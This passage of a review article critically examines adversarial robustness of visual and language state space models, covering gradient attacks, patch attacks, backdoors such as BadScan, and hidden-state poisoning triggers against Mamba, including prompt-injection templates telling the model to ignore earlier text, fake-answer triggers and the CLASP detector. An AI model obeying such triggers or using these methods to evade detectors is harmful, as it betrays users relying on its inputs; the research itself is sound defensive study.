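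Malik and colleagues conclude that visual SSMs withstand ordinary PGD better than the other families. At a perturbation size of 1/255, VMamba did better than Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt, but its lead over Swin fell from 11.4 points for the tiny models to 3.0 for the base ones. The conclusion doesn't hold for MambaVision, whose base version had the lowest accuracy of the five base models, at 28.8%. ResNet-50 scored 29.7%, higher than every tiny model, including VMamba. At 4/255, every model's accuracy was below 1%.

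### Which parameters the attack uses

Du and colleagues also asked which parts of VMamba's recurrence make it vulnerable. They repeated the PGD attack four times, each time blocking the gradient through one of A, B, C or Δ. This changed only the attacker's information, not the model, so if accuracy rose when they blocked a gradient, that gradient had been helping the attack.

The table gives accuracy under PGD in per cent. The last column shows Swin under the ordinary attack.

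| VMamba model | Full gradient | B blocked | C blocked | Δ blocked | Swin of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.3 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 7.3 |
| Small | 34.5 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 18.3 |
| Base | 33.8 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| Base, second version | 34.7 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 25.5 | 21.6 |

Blocking B weakened the attack on every model, and blocking C clearly weakened it on the two base models. Du and colleagues conclude that B and C are the main sources of vulnerability and that this vulnerability grows with model size. The first conclusion fits the previous section's bound on the output error, which grows with B and C. The evidence for growth with size is less consistent, because B mattered most in the small model.

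Blocking A's gradient changed nothing. A is fixed after training and doesn't depend on the image, so no path runs from the pixels through A to the output. Blocking its gradient therefore can't affect an attack on the pixels, however robust the model is. This explanation is simpler than Du and colleagues' inference that PGD has trouble estimating A's gradient, which may help stabilise the model.

The most important result is that the attack got stronger on the small and base models when the attacker blocked the gradient through Δ, and the base model's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2%. Δ masks gradients here, since this slightly different attack finds adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses. Du and colleagues interpret the result as a defence that Δ provides and suggest that designers should strengthen it, but an attacker can block the gradient with a trivial change to the code.

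The comparison should therefore use the lower figure, which removes most of VMamba's advantage at the base size. The lead over Swin shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6, and for the second base version from 13.1 to 3.9. The small model still leads by 9.5 points and the tiny one by 21.0. Swin might also lose accuracy to an attack designed for it, so these gaps aren't final.

It is unclear why the gradient of Δ misleads the attack. One possibility is that Δ acts through an exponential and affects everything stored earlier in the scan, so a gradient computed at one point poorly predicts the effect of a full step. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

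*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studies these parameters without an attacker. It replaces the input-dependent values of Δ or B in one block of tiny MambaVision and measures accuracy on 50,000 images. In one block, fixing Δ at mean values lowered accuracy by 0.06 points, and shuffling its values lowered it by 1.17. If single blocks don't need an input-dependent Δ, a designer might be able to fix it in some blocks, which would stop an attacker from manipulating it there, with little loss of accuracy. The study doesn't test this under attack, and fixing Δ in many blocks at once could lower accuracy far more.

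### Transferred attacks

An attacker without access to a target model can build adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and hope they transfer to the target. Researchers can also use transfer to check for gradient masking, because the examples don't depend on the target's gradients.

VMamba showed no clear advantage against adversarial examples transferred from another model. Malik and colleagues generated the examples on ResNet-50 using MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Tiny VMamba kept 73.0% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for tiny ConvNeXt, 73.3% for tiny ViT and 75.3% for tiny Swin. Among the base models, VMamba kept 77.8%, level with ConvNeXt and below Swin's 82.3% and ViT's 88.2%. Transferred examples are weaker than direct attacks, so similar scores here don't prove equal robustness. But they don't support the large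 leads that appear when each model is attacked using its own gradients.

Du and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred unevenly between VMamba and Swin. At the tiny size, examples built on VMamba reduced Swin's accuracy from 81.2% to 68.4%, while examples built on Swin reduced VMamba's from 82.2% to 73.9%. At the base size, the direction reversed for only one of the two versions of VMamba. Examples built on tiny DeiT had little effect on tiny VMamba, which kept 79.4% accuracy, but reduced tiny Vim's accuracy from 76.1% to 66.4%. Du and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' overall layout, since VMamba shares Swin's hierarchy of scales and Vim is built like ViT.

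Malik and colleagues tested two releases of VMamba, and their results support that explanation. The results also show that the SSM itself has little influence on transfer. MI-FGSM examples built on the newer tiny model reduced the older model's accuracy to 52.1% and ConvNeXt's to 50.8%. Examples built on the older model reduced Swin's accuracy to 50.8% and the newer VMamba's to 59.9%. The two releases were therefore not especially vulnerable to each other's examples despite sharing a recurrent design, although transfer between sizes of the same release was much stronger.

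### Hostile patches

Du and colleagues also used Patch-Fool, an attack designed for vision transformers. It can change pixels by any amount, but only inside chosen patches. They ran it for 250 iterations on 2,500 images, attacking one to four of each image's 196 patches, picked at random.

One adversarial patch reduced tiny VMamba's accuracy from 83.1% to 50.7%, and four reduced it to 11.5%. Tiny Swin's accuracy fell to 40.3% with one patch and 2.2% with four. Base VMamba was 59.7% accurate with one patch and 10.2% with four, compared with 43.7% and 2.2% for base Swin. The plain transformers did far worse, with base DeiT falling to 25.4% with one patch and 0% with three.

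By these figures, VMamba also has an advantage on patches. Yet *State Space Models*, a later version by Du, Li and Xu for an ICML 2025 workshop, describes visual SSMs as better than transformers against whole-image attacks "but vulnerable to patch-specific attacks". The 2024 results show that VMamba is vulnerable to patch attacks, but not that it is more vulnerable than a transformer. An attacker who controls four patches, about 2% of an image, defeats VMamba on most images.

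The 2024 version mentions one weakness of VMamba relative to Swin. When the attacker used four patches instead of one, accuracy fell further in most VMamba models than in Swin. At the base size, it fell by 49.6 points in VMamba and 41.6 in Swin. But VMamba had higher accuracy with one patch, and the base model retained 17% of that accuracy with four patches, while base Swin retained 5%.

Overlapping patches may make Vim more vulnerable to patch attacks. With one hostile patch, small Vim kept 63.5% accuracy, while the variant with overlapping patches kept 55.2%, even though that variant was more robust against whole-image attacks. A hostile patch that fills one token in the standard model can reach up to nine in the overlapping one, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the overlapping variant did slightly better among the tiny models.

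All these attacks put the patches in random places, but a real attacker would look for the most damaging place. Du and colleagues attacked each of the 196 positions in turn on 500 images and found that Tiny VMamba was most vulnerable near the centre, while Tiny Swin's accuracy varied by position with no such pattern.

Du and colleagues suggest that VMamba's scan generally ends at the centre, but the scan they describe runs along rows and columns and so ends at the edges of the image. The averaging step before VMamba's classifier also gives the end of a scan no special weight. An erasing patch would still do the most damage near the centre, because it separates the most pairs of patches there. Recording Δ at the attacked patch would show whether this happens. A simpler explanation is that photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Swin should then show the same weakness, though differences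 of a few points between positions can arise by chance with 500 images and could have hidden it.

### Missing and shuffled patches

Tests that remove parts of an image don't use gradients, so they avoid the problem of gradient masking. They involve no adversary, because the researchers remove parts at random or by a simple rule.

When Malik and colleagues blanked half of the 16-pixel patches at random, tiny Swin kept 91.1% accuracy, tiny VMamba 86.5%, tiny ViT 72.5% and tiny ConvNeXt 70.1%. The hybrid MambaVision kept only 61.8%. Small VMamba kept 78.4%, below small ViT's 85.1%, which contradicts Malik and colleagues' statement that VMamba consistently beats ViT and ConvNeXt on this test. Du and colleagues also found that Swin did much better than VMamba when patches were missing.

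The ranking reverses when single pixels are missing instead of whole patches. With half the pixels blanked, tiny VMamba kept 32.6% and tiny Swin 18.8%. Du and colleagues saw the same reversal. They also found that VMamba loses far more accuracy when the missing pixels are spread over the image than when they are grouped in patches, which they attribute to small errors accumulating in the hidden state along the scan.

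The baselines weaken that explanation. With half the image missing, the difference between losing patches and losing pixels was 54 points for tiny VMamba and 72 for tiny Swin, which has no recurrent state. Tiny ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also lost 44 points. Scattered missing pixels spoil every local texture in the image, which harms all of these designs.

Malik and colleagues also removed information gradually along VMamba's scan directions, which should hurt a recurrent model if it depends on an unbroken sequence. VMamba and ConvNeXt held up best, and ViT did poorly. In another test, they used a separate model to locate the subject and removed the foreground first. With half the image removed, tiny VMamba and tiny Swin were nearly level, at 91.0% and 90.2%. Swin led when little of the image remained.

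The two studies report conflicting results on shuffled patches. Du and colleagues found that tiny and small VMamba fell behind Swin once the grid was finer than 2 × 2, and they concluded that VMamba is highly sensitive to spatial order. Malik and colleagues found tiny VMamba slightly ahead of Swin with 16 shuffled pieces (91.7% to 90.7%) but behind with 64 (73.7% to 76.6%), while base VMamba stayed ahead throughout. ViT was much less robust in their experiment, with the tiny model scoring 19.1% at 64 pieces.

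### Corruptions and frequency-limited attacks

ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of ordinary damage to photographs, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. Malik and colleagues report each model's error relative to that of ResNet-50, which is set at 100, so lower scores are better. Among tiny models, VMamba scored 65.1, ConvNeXt 67.6, Swin 77.9 and ViT 153.7. Among base models, VMamba scored 53.8 and Swin 65.0, but ViT did best with 42.3, possibly because its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection.

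The tiny MambaVision averaged 66.6 but did much worse on noise. It scored 115.3 on Gaussian noise, worse than ResNet-50 and about twice VMamba's 56.8, and its scores on the other noise types were similarly bad. Attention layers evidently don't protect a hybrid against every kind of corruption, but MambaVision and VMamba differ in too many ways to attribute the weakness to attention.

As with the white-box attacks, VMamba's advantage over Swin shrinks with model size on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are difficult for models to classify. Du and colleagues found tiny VMamba 5.8 points ahead of tiny Swin, but base VMamba 0.6 points behind base Swin. Malik and colleagues found that the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.4. Gradient masking cannot explain this pattern, because collecting these photographs does not involve computing gradients.

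Malik and colleagues also limited PGD to particular spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, and high frequencies are fine detail. Under low-frequency attacks at 16/255, tiny VMamba had 91.2% accuracy, tiny Swin 91.3% and tiny ViT only 46.3%. High-frequency attacks at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 5.7% for VMamba, 2.1% for Swin and 4.4% for ConvNeXt. Base ViT had the highest accuracy under these attacks, at 26.2%.

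The low-frequency scores are probably too high. When the attack's budget grew from 12/255 to 16/255, accuracy rose slightly in all three MambaVision models and in ResNet-50. A perfect attack can't do worse with a larger budget, since it can still use every change the smaller budget allowed. The rises were only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they suggest the attack stopped improving before it found the most damaging changes.

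### Adversarial fine-tuning and backdoors

Qi and colleagues trained small SSMs from scratch on attacked images, whereas Malik and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models with TRADES at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 100 steps of PGD. On Imagenette, a small set of full-size photographs, tiny VMamba did best on both clean and attacked images, with Swin close behind and ViT last. On CIFAR-10, ViT did better than VMamba. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they give a model far fewer patches to scan. A ranking from one image size may therefore not apply to another.

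In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before the model is in use, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that visual SSMs resist backdoors about as well as ViT but less well than similar gated convolutional networks without an SSM. The comparison with gated networks comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the recurrence. The study also finds that altering the patches disrupts ordinary triggers, but that an attacker can get around this by repeating the trigger in every patch.

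*BadViM* (2025) hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it achieves a higher attack success rate than three earlier attacks on visual Mamba models. One of them, *BadScan* (2024), changes the model's code instead of its training data. When the trigger appears, the altered code replaces VMamba's normal scan with one that uses different scanning patterns. The backdoor survives complete retraining because it is part of the architecture, but an attacker who can replace a model's code could also sabotage a transformer. *BadScan* also describes visual SSMs as generally robust to existing backdoors. That is compatible with their being only as robust as ViT, so it doesn't show that the recurrence protects them.

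### Where the results disagree

The table gives the main results for the tiny and base models, in that order. The first four rows come from Du and colleagues and the other nine from Malik and colleagues. Entries are accuracies in per cent except in the last row, where lower is better. The last column shows DeiT in the first four rows and ViT in the others.

| Test | VMamba | Swin | ConvNeXt | DeiT or ViT |
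|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile patch | 50.7 / 59.7 | 40.3 / 43.7 | – | 4.9 / 25.4 |
| Four hostile patches | 11.5 / 10.2 | 2.2 / 2.2 | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 48.6 / 53.9 | 33.8 / 49.8 | – | 22.3 / 46.3 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 28.3 / 33.8 | 7.3 / 21.6 | – | 6.1 / 21.6 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 24.0 / 33.1 | 12.6 / 30.1 | 20.2 / 31.0 | 11.1 / 30.9 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 42.9 / 51.2 | 28.9 / 54.8 | 36.4 / 51.3 | 2.3 / 24.2 |
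| MI-FGSM from ResNet-50, 8/255 | 73.0 / 77.8 | 75.3 / 82.3 | 72.0 / 77.8 | 73.3 / 88.2 |
| Low-frequency PGD, 16/255 | 91.2 / 92.2 | 91.3 / 93.3 | 89.5 / 91.7 | 46.3 / 77.3 |
| High-frequency PGD, 8/255 | 5.7 / 10.4 | 2.1 / 9.3 | 4.4 / 8.8 | 5.5 / 26.2 |
| Half of patches missing | 86.5 / 90.9 | 91.1 / 93.3 | 70.1 / 88.8 | 72.5 / 89.2 |
| Half of pixels missing | 32.6 / 42.1 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 26.1 / 47.3 | 5.1 / 43.3 |
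| 64 shuffled pieces | 73.7 / 80.8 | 76.6 / 80.1 | 63.3 / 69.4 | 19.1 / 55.5 |
| Common corruptions (error) | 65.1 / 53.8 | 77.9 / 65.0 | 67.6 / 56.9 | 153.7 / 42.3 |

The two PGD rows use the same budget, but VMamba's lead over Swin at the base size is 12.2 points in one and 3.0 in the other. The test images differ between the two studies. Tiny VMamba classified 97.4% of the intact images correctly in the occlusion experiments by Malik and colleagues, and their attack results imply a similarly easy set, whereas Du and colleagues started from 82.2% on the whole validation set. Easier images should raise every model's score, but VMamba scored lower on them under attack, so the images can't be the only cause. Du and colleagues also used only five PGD steps, which may have been too few against VMamba.

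The models also differ. The base VMamba that Du and colleagues tested classified 83.2% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while the two releases that Malik and colleagues compared reached 83.5% and 83.8%. Adversarial examples transferred between those two releases no better than between VMamba and ConvNeXt, so using a different release could plausibly reverse a close result, such as the one on shuffled patches.

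Neither study designed an attack for VMamba, unless one counts blocking gradients, which Du and colleagues did to explain the model's robustness rather than measure it. Neither ran AutoAttack or a gradient-free search on the ImageNet models. Gradient masking may therefore explain part of VMamba's lead under white-box attack, and there is direct evidence of it for the small and base models. Tiny VMamba's large lead over Swin under PGD persisted when gradients were blocked, but it disappeared when both models were tested on adversarial examples built on ResNet-50.

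The baselines don't share a training recipe either. Both studies used models trained by other groups, with different data augmentation and, for base ViT, additional data. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks rested on similarly unequal comparisons. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) comes closer to a shared recipe by pretraining ViT, Mamba and a linear-attention model with the same self-supervised method, DINO. It includes no adversarial attacks, but ViT was the most accurate on five altered or more difficult versions of ImageNet, followed by Mamba and then linear attention.

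## Text that overwrites the hidden state of Mamba language models

Hidden state poisoning attacks (HiSPAs) are meant to make a model forget what it has read, rather than assign a wrong label as in attacks on image classifiers. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that an agent might forget a rule its developer stated at the start, a restriction on who may see a file, or a tag that marks a passage as confidential. Their main experiments test a simpler case, in which a model reads a scientific abstract, then a short hostile text called a trigger, and must still answer questions about the abstract.

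### The argument from contraction

One token with a large step size can clear a state of a single number, as an earlier example showed. Le Mercier and colleagues extend this to a whole layer and a trigger of several tokens. Their proof starts from a set of tokens that each leave at most a fraction ρ of the old state, with ρ below 1. After L such tokens the state is

h_(t+L) = (A_(t+L) ⋯ A_(t+1)) h_t + (whatever the L tokens wrote).

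The first term is all that remains of the old state, and its size is at most ρ^L ‖h_t‖, so it shrinks geometrically as the trigger gets longer.

Let m be the size of the largest write that any token in the set can make. The attacker puts that token last, where no later part of the trigger can shrink its contribution. Its write is larger than the remainder of the old state once ρ^L ‖h_t‖ < m, which means

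L > log(‖h_t‖ / m) / (−log ρ).

If the old state is ten times the size of the largest write, an attacker needs four tokens to shrink it below the size of that write when each token halves the state, and 230 when each token keeps 99% of it.

The proof applies to ordinary text as well as hostile text. Every token shrinks the state a little, so any sufficiently long passage meets the condition. The threat in practice depends on how small ρ gets for tokens an attacker can use, which only measurement can establish. Later layers can also amplify a weak signal, so the old contents may remain readable after they become smaller than the new ones.

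The same proof covers Mamba-2, where one small decay factor erases every entry in a head at once, whereas in Mamba the slowly decaying entries would last longer. But ρ in Mamba-2 is the largest decay factor across all heads, so the attacker needs tokens that clear many heads together. Le Mercier and colleagues regard this as an obstacle specific to Mamba-2, but Mamba computes a separate step size for each channel, so an attacker there has much the same problem.

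They also ran an automated search for six-token strings that overwrite the state of Mamba's first layer. They compared the state after a text plus the string with the state after the string alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The search produced nonsense strings, the best of which reached a similarity of 0.997. The mismatch shrank roughly exponentially from the second token on, as the theory predicts. The result covers only one of 64 layers, and some information about the text could survive even in that layer, because a few large entries can dominate cosine similarity.

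### The RoBench-25 benchmark

To test how triggers affect a complete model, Le Mercier and colleagues built RoBench-25 from the abstracts of 120 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They chose recent papers so that models would not know the answers from training. GPT-5 wrote two questions about each abstract, one with the answer "true" and one with the answer "false", and a human and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them.

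Each prompt starts with a target abstract of about 260 tokens, followed by the trigger, up to six unrelated abstracts and then the questions. The researchers made 120 draws for each trigger, using each abstract as the target once. They repeated the test in four settings, with or without an opening warning to disregard any instruction to forget, and with or without a closing reminder that names the target abstract.

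The benchmark's score rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1:

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5).

An accuracy of 62% gives a score of (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.24. Small changes in accuracy near chance look large on this scale, since a drop from 62% to 56% halves the score.

Mamba generated 240 answers per trigger in each setting, or 960 in all. Sampling error on 240 answers is about three percentage points, so a single score near the bottom of the scale is not very informative.

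### How much Mamba loses

The seven hand-written triggers follow known prompt-injection templates. Some are instructions to ignore the preceding text, while others imitate a system message or a model response stating that the model's memory is gone.

Without defensive instructions, Mamba-2.8b scored 0.242 on clean prompts and an average of 0.091 with a trigger, a fall of 62%. This corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 62.1% to 54.5%. Across the four settings pooled, accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%. Five of the seven triggers lowered it by a statistically significant 5 to 8 points, and the other two lowered it by about 2 points each.

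Mamba's accuracy under one of those two weak triggers, a fake spam warning, is 59.7%, but an earlier version of the paper reported it as zero because of a decoding error. The code found the start of each answer by counting characters in the prompt, and for this trigger the count was off by one, so "True" became "rue" and the scorer marked it wrong. The same letter was missing from three transformers' answers, which helped Le Mercier and colleagues recognise the error.

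The table gives scores on clean prompts and the range of scores with the seven triggers. Mamba-2's prompts included the closing reminder. The rows for Mamba, Pythia, SmolLM3 and Jamba show results from prompts without defensive instructions.

| Model | Type | No trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Pure SSM, base model | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Pure SSM, base model | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
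| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer, base model | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

The results with the closing reminder give some reason to doubt Le Mercier and colleagues' description of the damage as irreversible. The reminder repeats only the abstract's title, yet it raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165. On clean prompts the gain was smaller, from 0.242 to 0.275. If a trigger had erased the abstract completely, the title should not have brought back its details. The differences are only a few accuracy points, so the result is suggestive at best. The opening warning lowered Mamba's score on clean prompts to 0.192, perhaps because it lengthened the input.

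### Fake answers and harmless ones

Mamba-2 scored only 0.117 on clean prompts, which corresponds to about 56% accuracy, so its score had little room to fall. Of the seven triggers, three lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, and another three raised it. The fake spam warning raised it most, to 0.267.

Le Mercier and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new triggers based on the results of earlier ones. Of the 95 they tried on Mamba-2, 37 brought the score to zero. All 37 imitated the start of an answer, usually with an instruction to ignore earlier text. Selecting triggers by their benchmark scores exaggerates the effect of the best ones, but chance is unlikely to explain so many zeros from triggers with the same format.

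Triggers with the same format but harmless content also worked. A fake answer about the weather reduced Mamba-2's score to 0.017. On the original Mamba, the most effective new trigger was a fake answer claiming that the text above had been deleted as unsafe, which lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. When the researchers changed the claim to say that the text was safe and stored, accuracy still fell by 5.4 points. They conclude that imitating an answer causes most of the performance loss and that telling the model to forget adds comparatively little.

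(The search on Mamba also exploited the decoding error. Of its 146 triggers, 38 scored almost nothing only because the code cut letters off the answers, and Le Mercier and colleagues exclude them.)

These controls make the mechanism less certain. Text that looks like an answer may produce large step sizes, because an answer often ends a topic in ordinary documents. The layer would then clear its state much as the theory describes. But Mamba and Mamba-2 are base models, which continue the pattern in their input, so a fake answer before the real questions could disturb that pattern without erasing anything from the state.

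Le Mercier and colleagues argue that Mamba has a genuine retrieval failure, because it answered every question with a valid "True" or "False". But those answers could still be biased toward one option. Half the statements are true and half are false, so a model that always answers "True" scores zero even if it remembers the whole abstract. Comparing accuracy on true and false statements, and measuring Δ while the model reads each trigger, would distinguish a retrieval failure from an answer bias.

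### Jamba and Nemotron

Without the opening warning, Jamba-1.7-Mini scored at least 0.992 under all seven hand-written triggers. This is consistent with its attention layers still being able to retrieve the abstract.

Le Mercier and colleagues did find a trigger that made Jamba collapse, by optimising a string with access to a model's internals. The string contains the special token that separates documents in training data. Instruction-tuned transformers from 3 to 70 billion parameters withstood it, which the researchers take as evidence that the vulnerability extends to large hybrids. But the token also makes Pythia collapse, which has no recurrent state. A model of any architecture learns to disregard the text before the token if it is trained to treat that text as a separate document. An earlier version of the paper describes the collapse as a mixed failure that is not specific to recurrent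 models.

The scores may also be wrong, because the faulty decoding code removes special tokens from the text before it cuts off the prompt by length. If the prompt contains such a marker, the cut comes too late and can remove the whole answer. The paper's appendix describes Mamba's score of zero with the marker alone as a decoding artefact, although another passage counts Mamba among the models that collapsed because of the marker. Jamba's and Pythia's collapse could have the same cause unless their answers went through the corrected parser.

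Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 on clean prompts. It scored between 0.900 and 1.000 with six triggers, and 0.958 with the special token. Only the fake spam warning lowered the score, to 0.683, a loss of about 10 accuracy points.

Nemotron has nearly twice as many attention layers per recurrent layer as Jamba, and Le Mercier and colleagues expected this to help it recover better. But the spam warning that lowered Nemotron's score left Jamba's at 1.000, had little effect on Mamba and improved Mamba-2's score. If all these models failed because the same text cleared their recurrent states, one would expect more overlap in the triggers that harm them, though the overlap need not be close because each model learns its own step sizes.

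### Whether the architecture is responsible

The argument that recurrence causes the weakness rests mainly on a comparison of Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, in which the attack lowered Mamba's score but not Pythia's. The two models have the same number of parameters and the same context window, and both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

Pythia's results can't show whether attention would protect information from the triggers, though, because Pythia was close to guessing even without them. Its clean score of 0.033 corresponds to about 52% accuracy. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the triggers improved this score by 41% on average (the scores they list give 59%), but the gain is only about one percentage point in accuracy. Mamba averaged 54.5% accuracy under attack, which is still better than Pythia without any attack.

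The paper answers this objection with SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size that scores at or near 1.000 with and without triggers, so it can clearly retrieve the information even when triggers are present. But unlike Mamba, SmolLM3 is instruction-tuned. That training taught it to tell a user's question from surrounding text, which should help against fake answers regardless of architecture. Its high score may also hide some damage, since a model with strong recall could lose some information and still answer simple true/false questions.

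Jamba is instruction-tuned like SmolLM3 and almost as resistant to the hand-written triggers, despite its high proportion of Mamba layers. Attention or instruction tuning may protect it, so Jamba doesn't show whether the weakness is architectural either. The comparison lacks an instruction-tuned pure SSM that scores near 1 on clean prompts. If such a model collapsed under the triggers while SmolLM3 did not, the case for an architectural weakness would be much stronger.

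In prompt-injection tests outside the benchmark, Le Mercier and colleagues also found that HiSPA-like text helped attacks on Jamba more than attacks on two Llama transformers. The measured effect on pure Mamba models is real but small, and the theory plausibly explains it. How these models compare with transformers is still unclear.

No other group appears to have published a rerun of RoBench-25. The nearest follow-up is *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), a preprint in which an independent researcher attacks Mamba's decay directly. Bonetto tracks the spectral radius of the decay matrix, which in Mamba is the fraction of its contents that the slowest-decaying state entry keeps from one token to the next. The attack uses gradients to find prompts that lower this fraction, from 0.98 to 0.32 in the main demonstration. Over ten tokens, that drop reduces what the entry keeps from 82% of its contents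 to about 0.001%.

Bonetto reports accuracy losses of 42 to 53 percentage points on recall, question answering, mathematics and code, far more than the hand-written triggers caused. The attack targets the decay itself, so it tests the proposed mechanism more directly, but it is not a replication because both the attack and the tasks are different. The claim that memory shrinks "from millions of tokens to mere dozens" needs care because it starts from a theoretical upper limit of 1.17 million tokens, while Bonetto puts the observed memory at no more than about a thousand.

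### Activity in blocks 28 to 37

Le Mercier and colleagues also looked for signs of an attack inside Mamba-2.8b. At the token just after the trigger, they measured the norm (length) of the vector that each of the 64 blocks passes on. They compared these norms with the benchmark scores for the seven triggers and the clean prompt. In blocks 28 to 37, larger norms went with lower scores, and the correlation was strongest at block 29 (−0.97).

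One proposed explanation is that the trigger saturates the state in the first block and the middle blocks then amplify the damage. Earlier studies found that Mamba stores and consolidates facts in its middle layers, so a disturbance there could plausibly stop the model from retrieving an abstract's details.

The −0.97, however, still includes the false zero for the fake spam warning. That trigger produced the largest norm at block 29, 12.06 compared with 9.49 on clean prompts, so its supposed total failure fitted the pattern perfectly. With the closing reminder, its corrected score is 0.275, the same as with no trigger. Recalculating the correlation from the published norms and the scores in that setting gives about −0.10. (Putting the zero back reproduces the −0.97.)

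Without the spam warning, the correlation across the other seven cases is still about −0.94, so the norms track the damage from most triggers. The exception is the text that disturbed block 29 most, which did no measurable harm to recall, so a large norm is not enough to make Mamba forget.

Even a perfect correlation across eight cases would not show that the norms cause the failure. The researchers picked the ten most correlated blocks out of 64, and with so few cases some blocks will correlate strongly by chance, though ten neighbouring ones are less likely to. Unusual formatting could also raise the norms and disrupt the answers separately. Replacing the output of block 29 with its value from a clean prompt would be a more convincing test. If that restored the correct answers, the block would be part of the cause.

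### Detecting triggers with CLASP

A signal that doesn't cause the failure can still help detect an attack. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) uses Mamba's internal activity to screen documents before another language model reads them. In the paper's example, an employer uses a model to compare job applicants, some of whom may have hidden a trigger in their résumés.

The dataset contains two altered copies of each of 2,483 résumés. One copy has up to two of 15 triggers at random positions, and the other has harmless sentences of similar form in the same places. The harmless copies prevent the detector from learning to treat every inserted line as suspicious.

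CLASP runs each document through Mamba and computes 409 numbers for every token. Of these, 45 come from 13 coordinates of the block outputs that are unusually active on triggers, and the rest summarise the outputs of 26 blocks with statistics such as the mean and the norm. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, then classifies each token separately, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise whole triggers. In the main results, the detector uses only the 200 most informative numbers. CLASP flags a document if it classifies at least one token as hostile, and it processes about 1,000 tokens, or roughly one résumé, per second.

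The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of trigger-containing documents that the detector flags).

| Test | F1 for documents |
|---|---|
| New résumés, familiar triggers | 99.3% |
| One trigger left out of training at a time | 96.9% |
| A group of similar triggers left out, average of three groups | 91.6% |
| The hardest of the three groups | 82.2% |

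These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For each test, Le Mercier and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the best F1 on that test, which an employer facing unknown triggers could not do. They also picked the 13 coordinates using a separate set of documents with triggers inserted by the same procedure, so the supposedly new triggers may have influenced that choice.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and a third of the test documents contained a trigger. The reported precision and recall imply that CLASP wrongly flags about 0.4% of safe documents with familiar triggers and about 9% with the hardest group. If 100 of 10,000 real résumés contained familiar triggers, CLASP would flag 99 of them and about 40 safe ones. If the triggers were like those in the hardest group, it would flag 83 of them and about 900 safe ones.

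Common causes of false alarms include semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I", all of which are normal in a résumé. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that these errors may affect some people more than others, depending on their writing style or language background, and recommend that a person review every flagged document.

CLASP is also trained on labels that don't always correspond to memory loss. The 15 triggers include a fake spam warning and the special end-of-document marker, both inputs of a kind whose zero scores on Mamba turned out to be decoding errors. CLASP evidently recognises text that resembles known attacks, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence that it detects a damaged hidden state.

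None of the tests includes an attacker who knows about CLASP and rewrites a trigger until it passes, although CLASP's developers acknowledge that someone could use the detector's output this way. Bonetto's SpectralGuard, which monitors the decay itself, was tested against adaptive attacks of this kind, and the strongest lowered its F1 from 0.961 to 0.842.

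## Prompt injection in Mamba, hybrid and transformer models

A prompt injection succeeds when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Forgetting earlier text does not count as success, but a model that forgets the user's task may carry out the injected one more readily. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with different architectures on prompt injection attacks in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*. Le Mercier and colleagues compared the hybrid Jamba-1.7-Mini with two Llama transformers and concluded that HiSPA-like text makes Jamba more vulnerable to prompt injection because of its recurrent layers.

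### Nine models in three groups

Llewellyn and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute wanted a method for people who must choose an architecture but can't afford to train a model of each kind. They searched Hugging Face for groups of base models with similar sizes and the same training data. If a difference between architectures appears in several groups from different developers, it is less likely to come from one developer's training setup.

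| Training data | Model | Architecture | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mamba-2.8b | Mamba | 64 |
| The Pile | Mamba-2-2.7b | Mamba-2 | 64 |
| The Pile | Mamba2attn-2.7b | Hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention | 64 |
| The Pile | Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 32 |
| The Pile | Transformer++ 2.7b | Transformer | 32 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 64 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon-7B | Transformer | 32 |
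| Undisclosed (Llama) | Llama-3.2-3B | Transformer | 28 |
| Undisclosed (Llama) | Llamba-3B | Mamba-2, distilled from a transformer | 28 |

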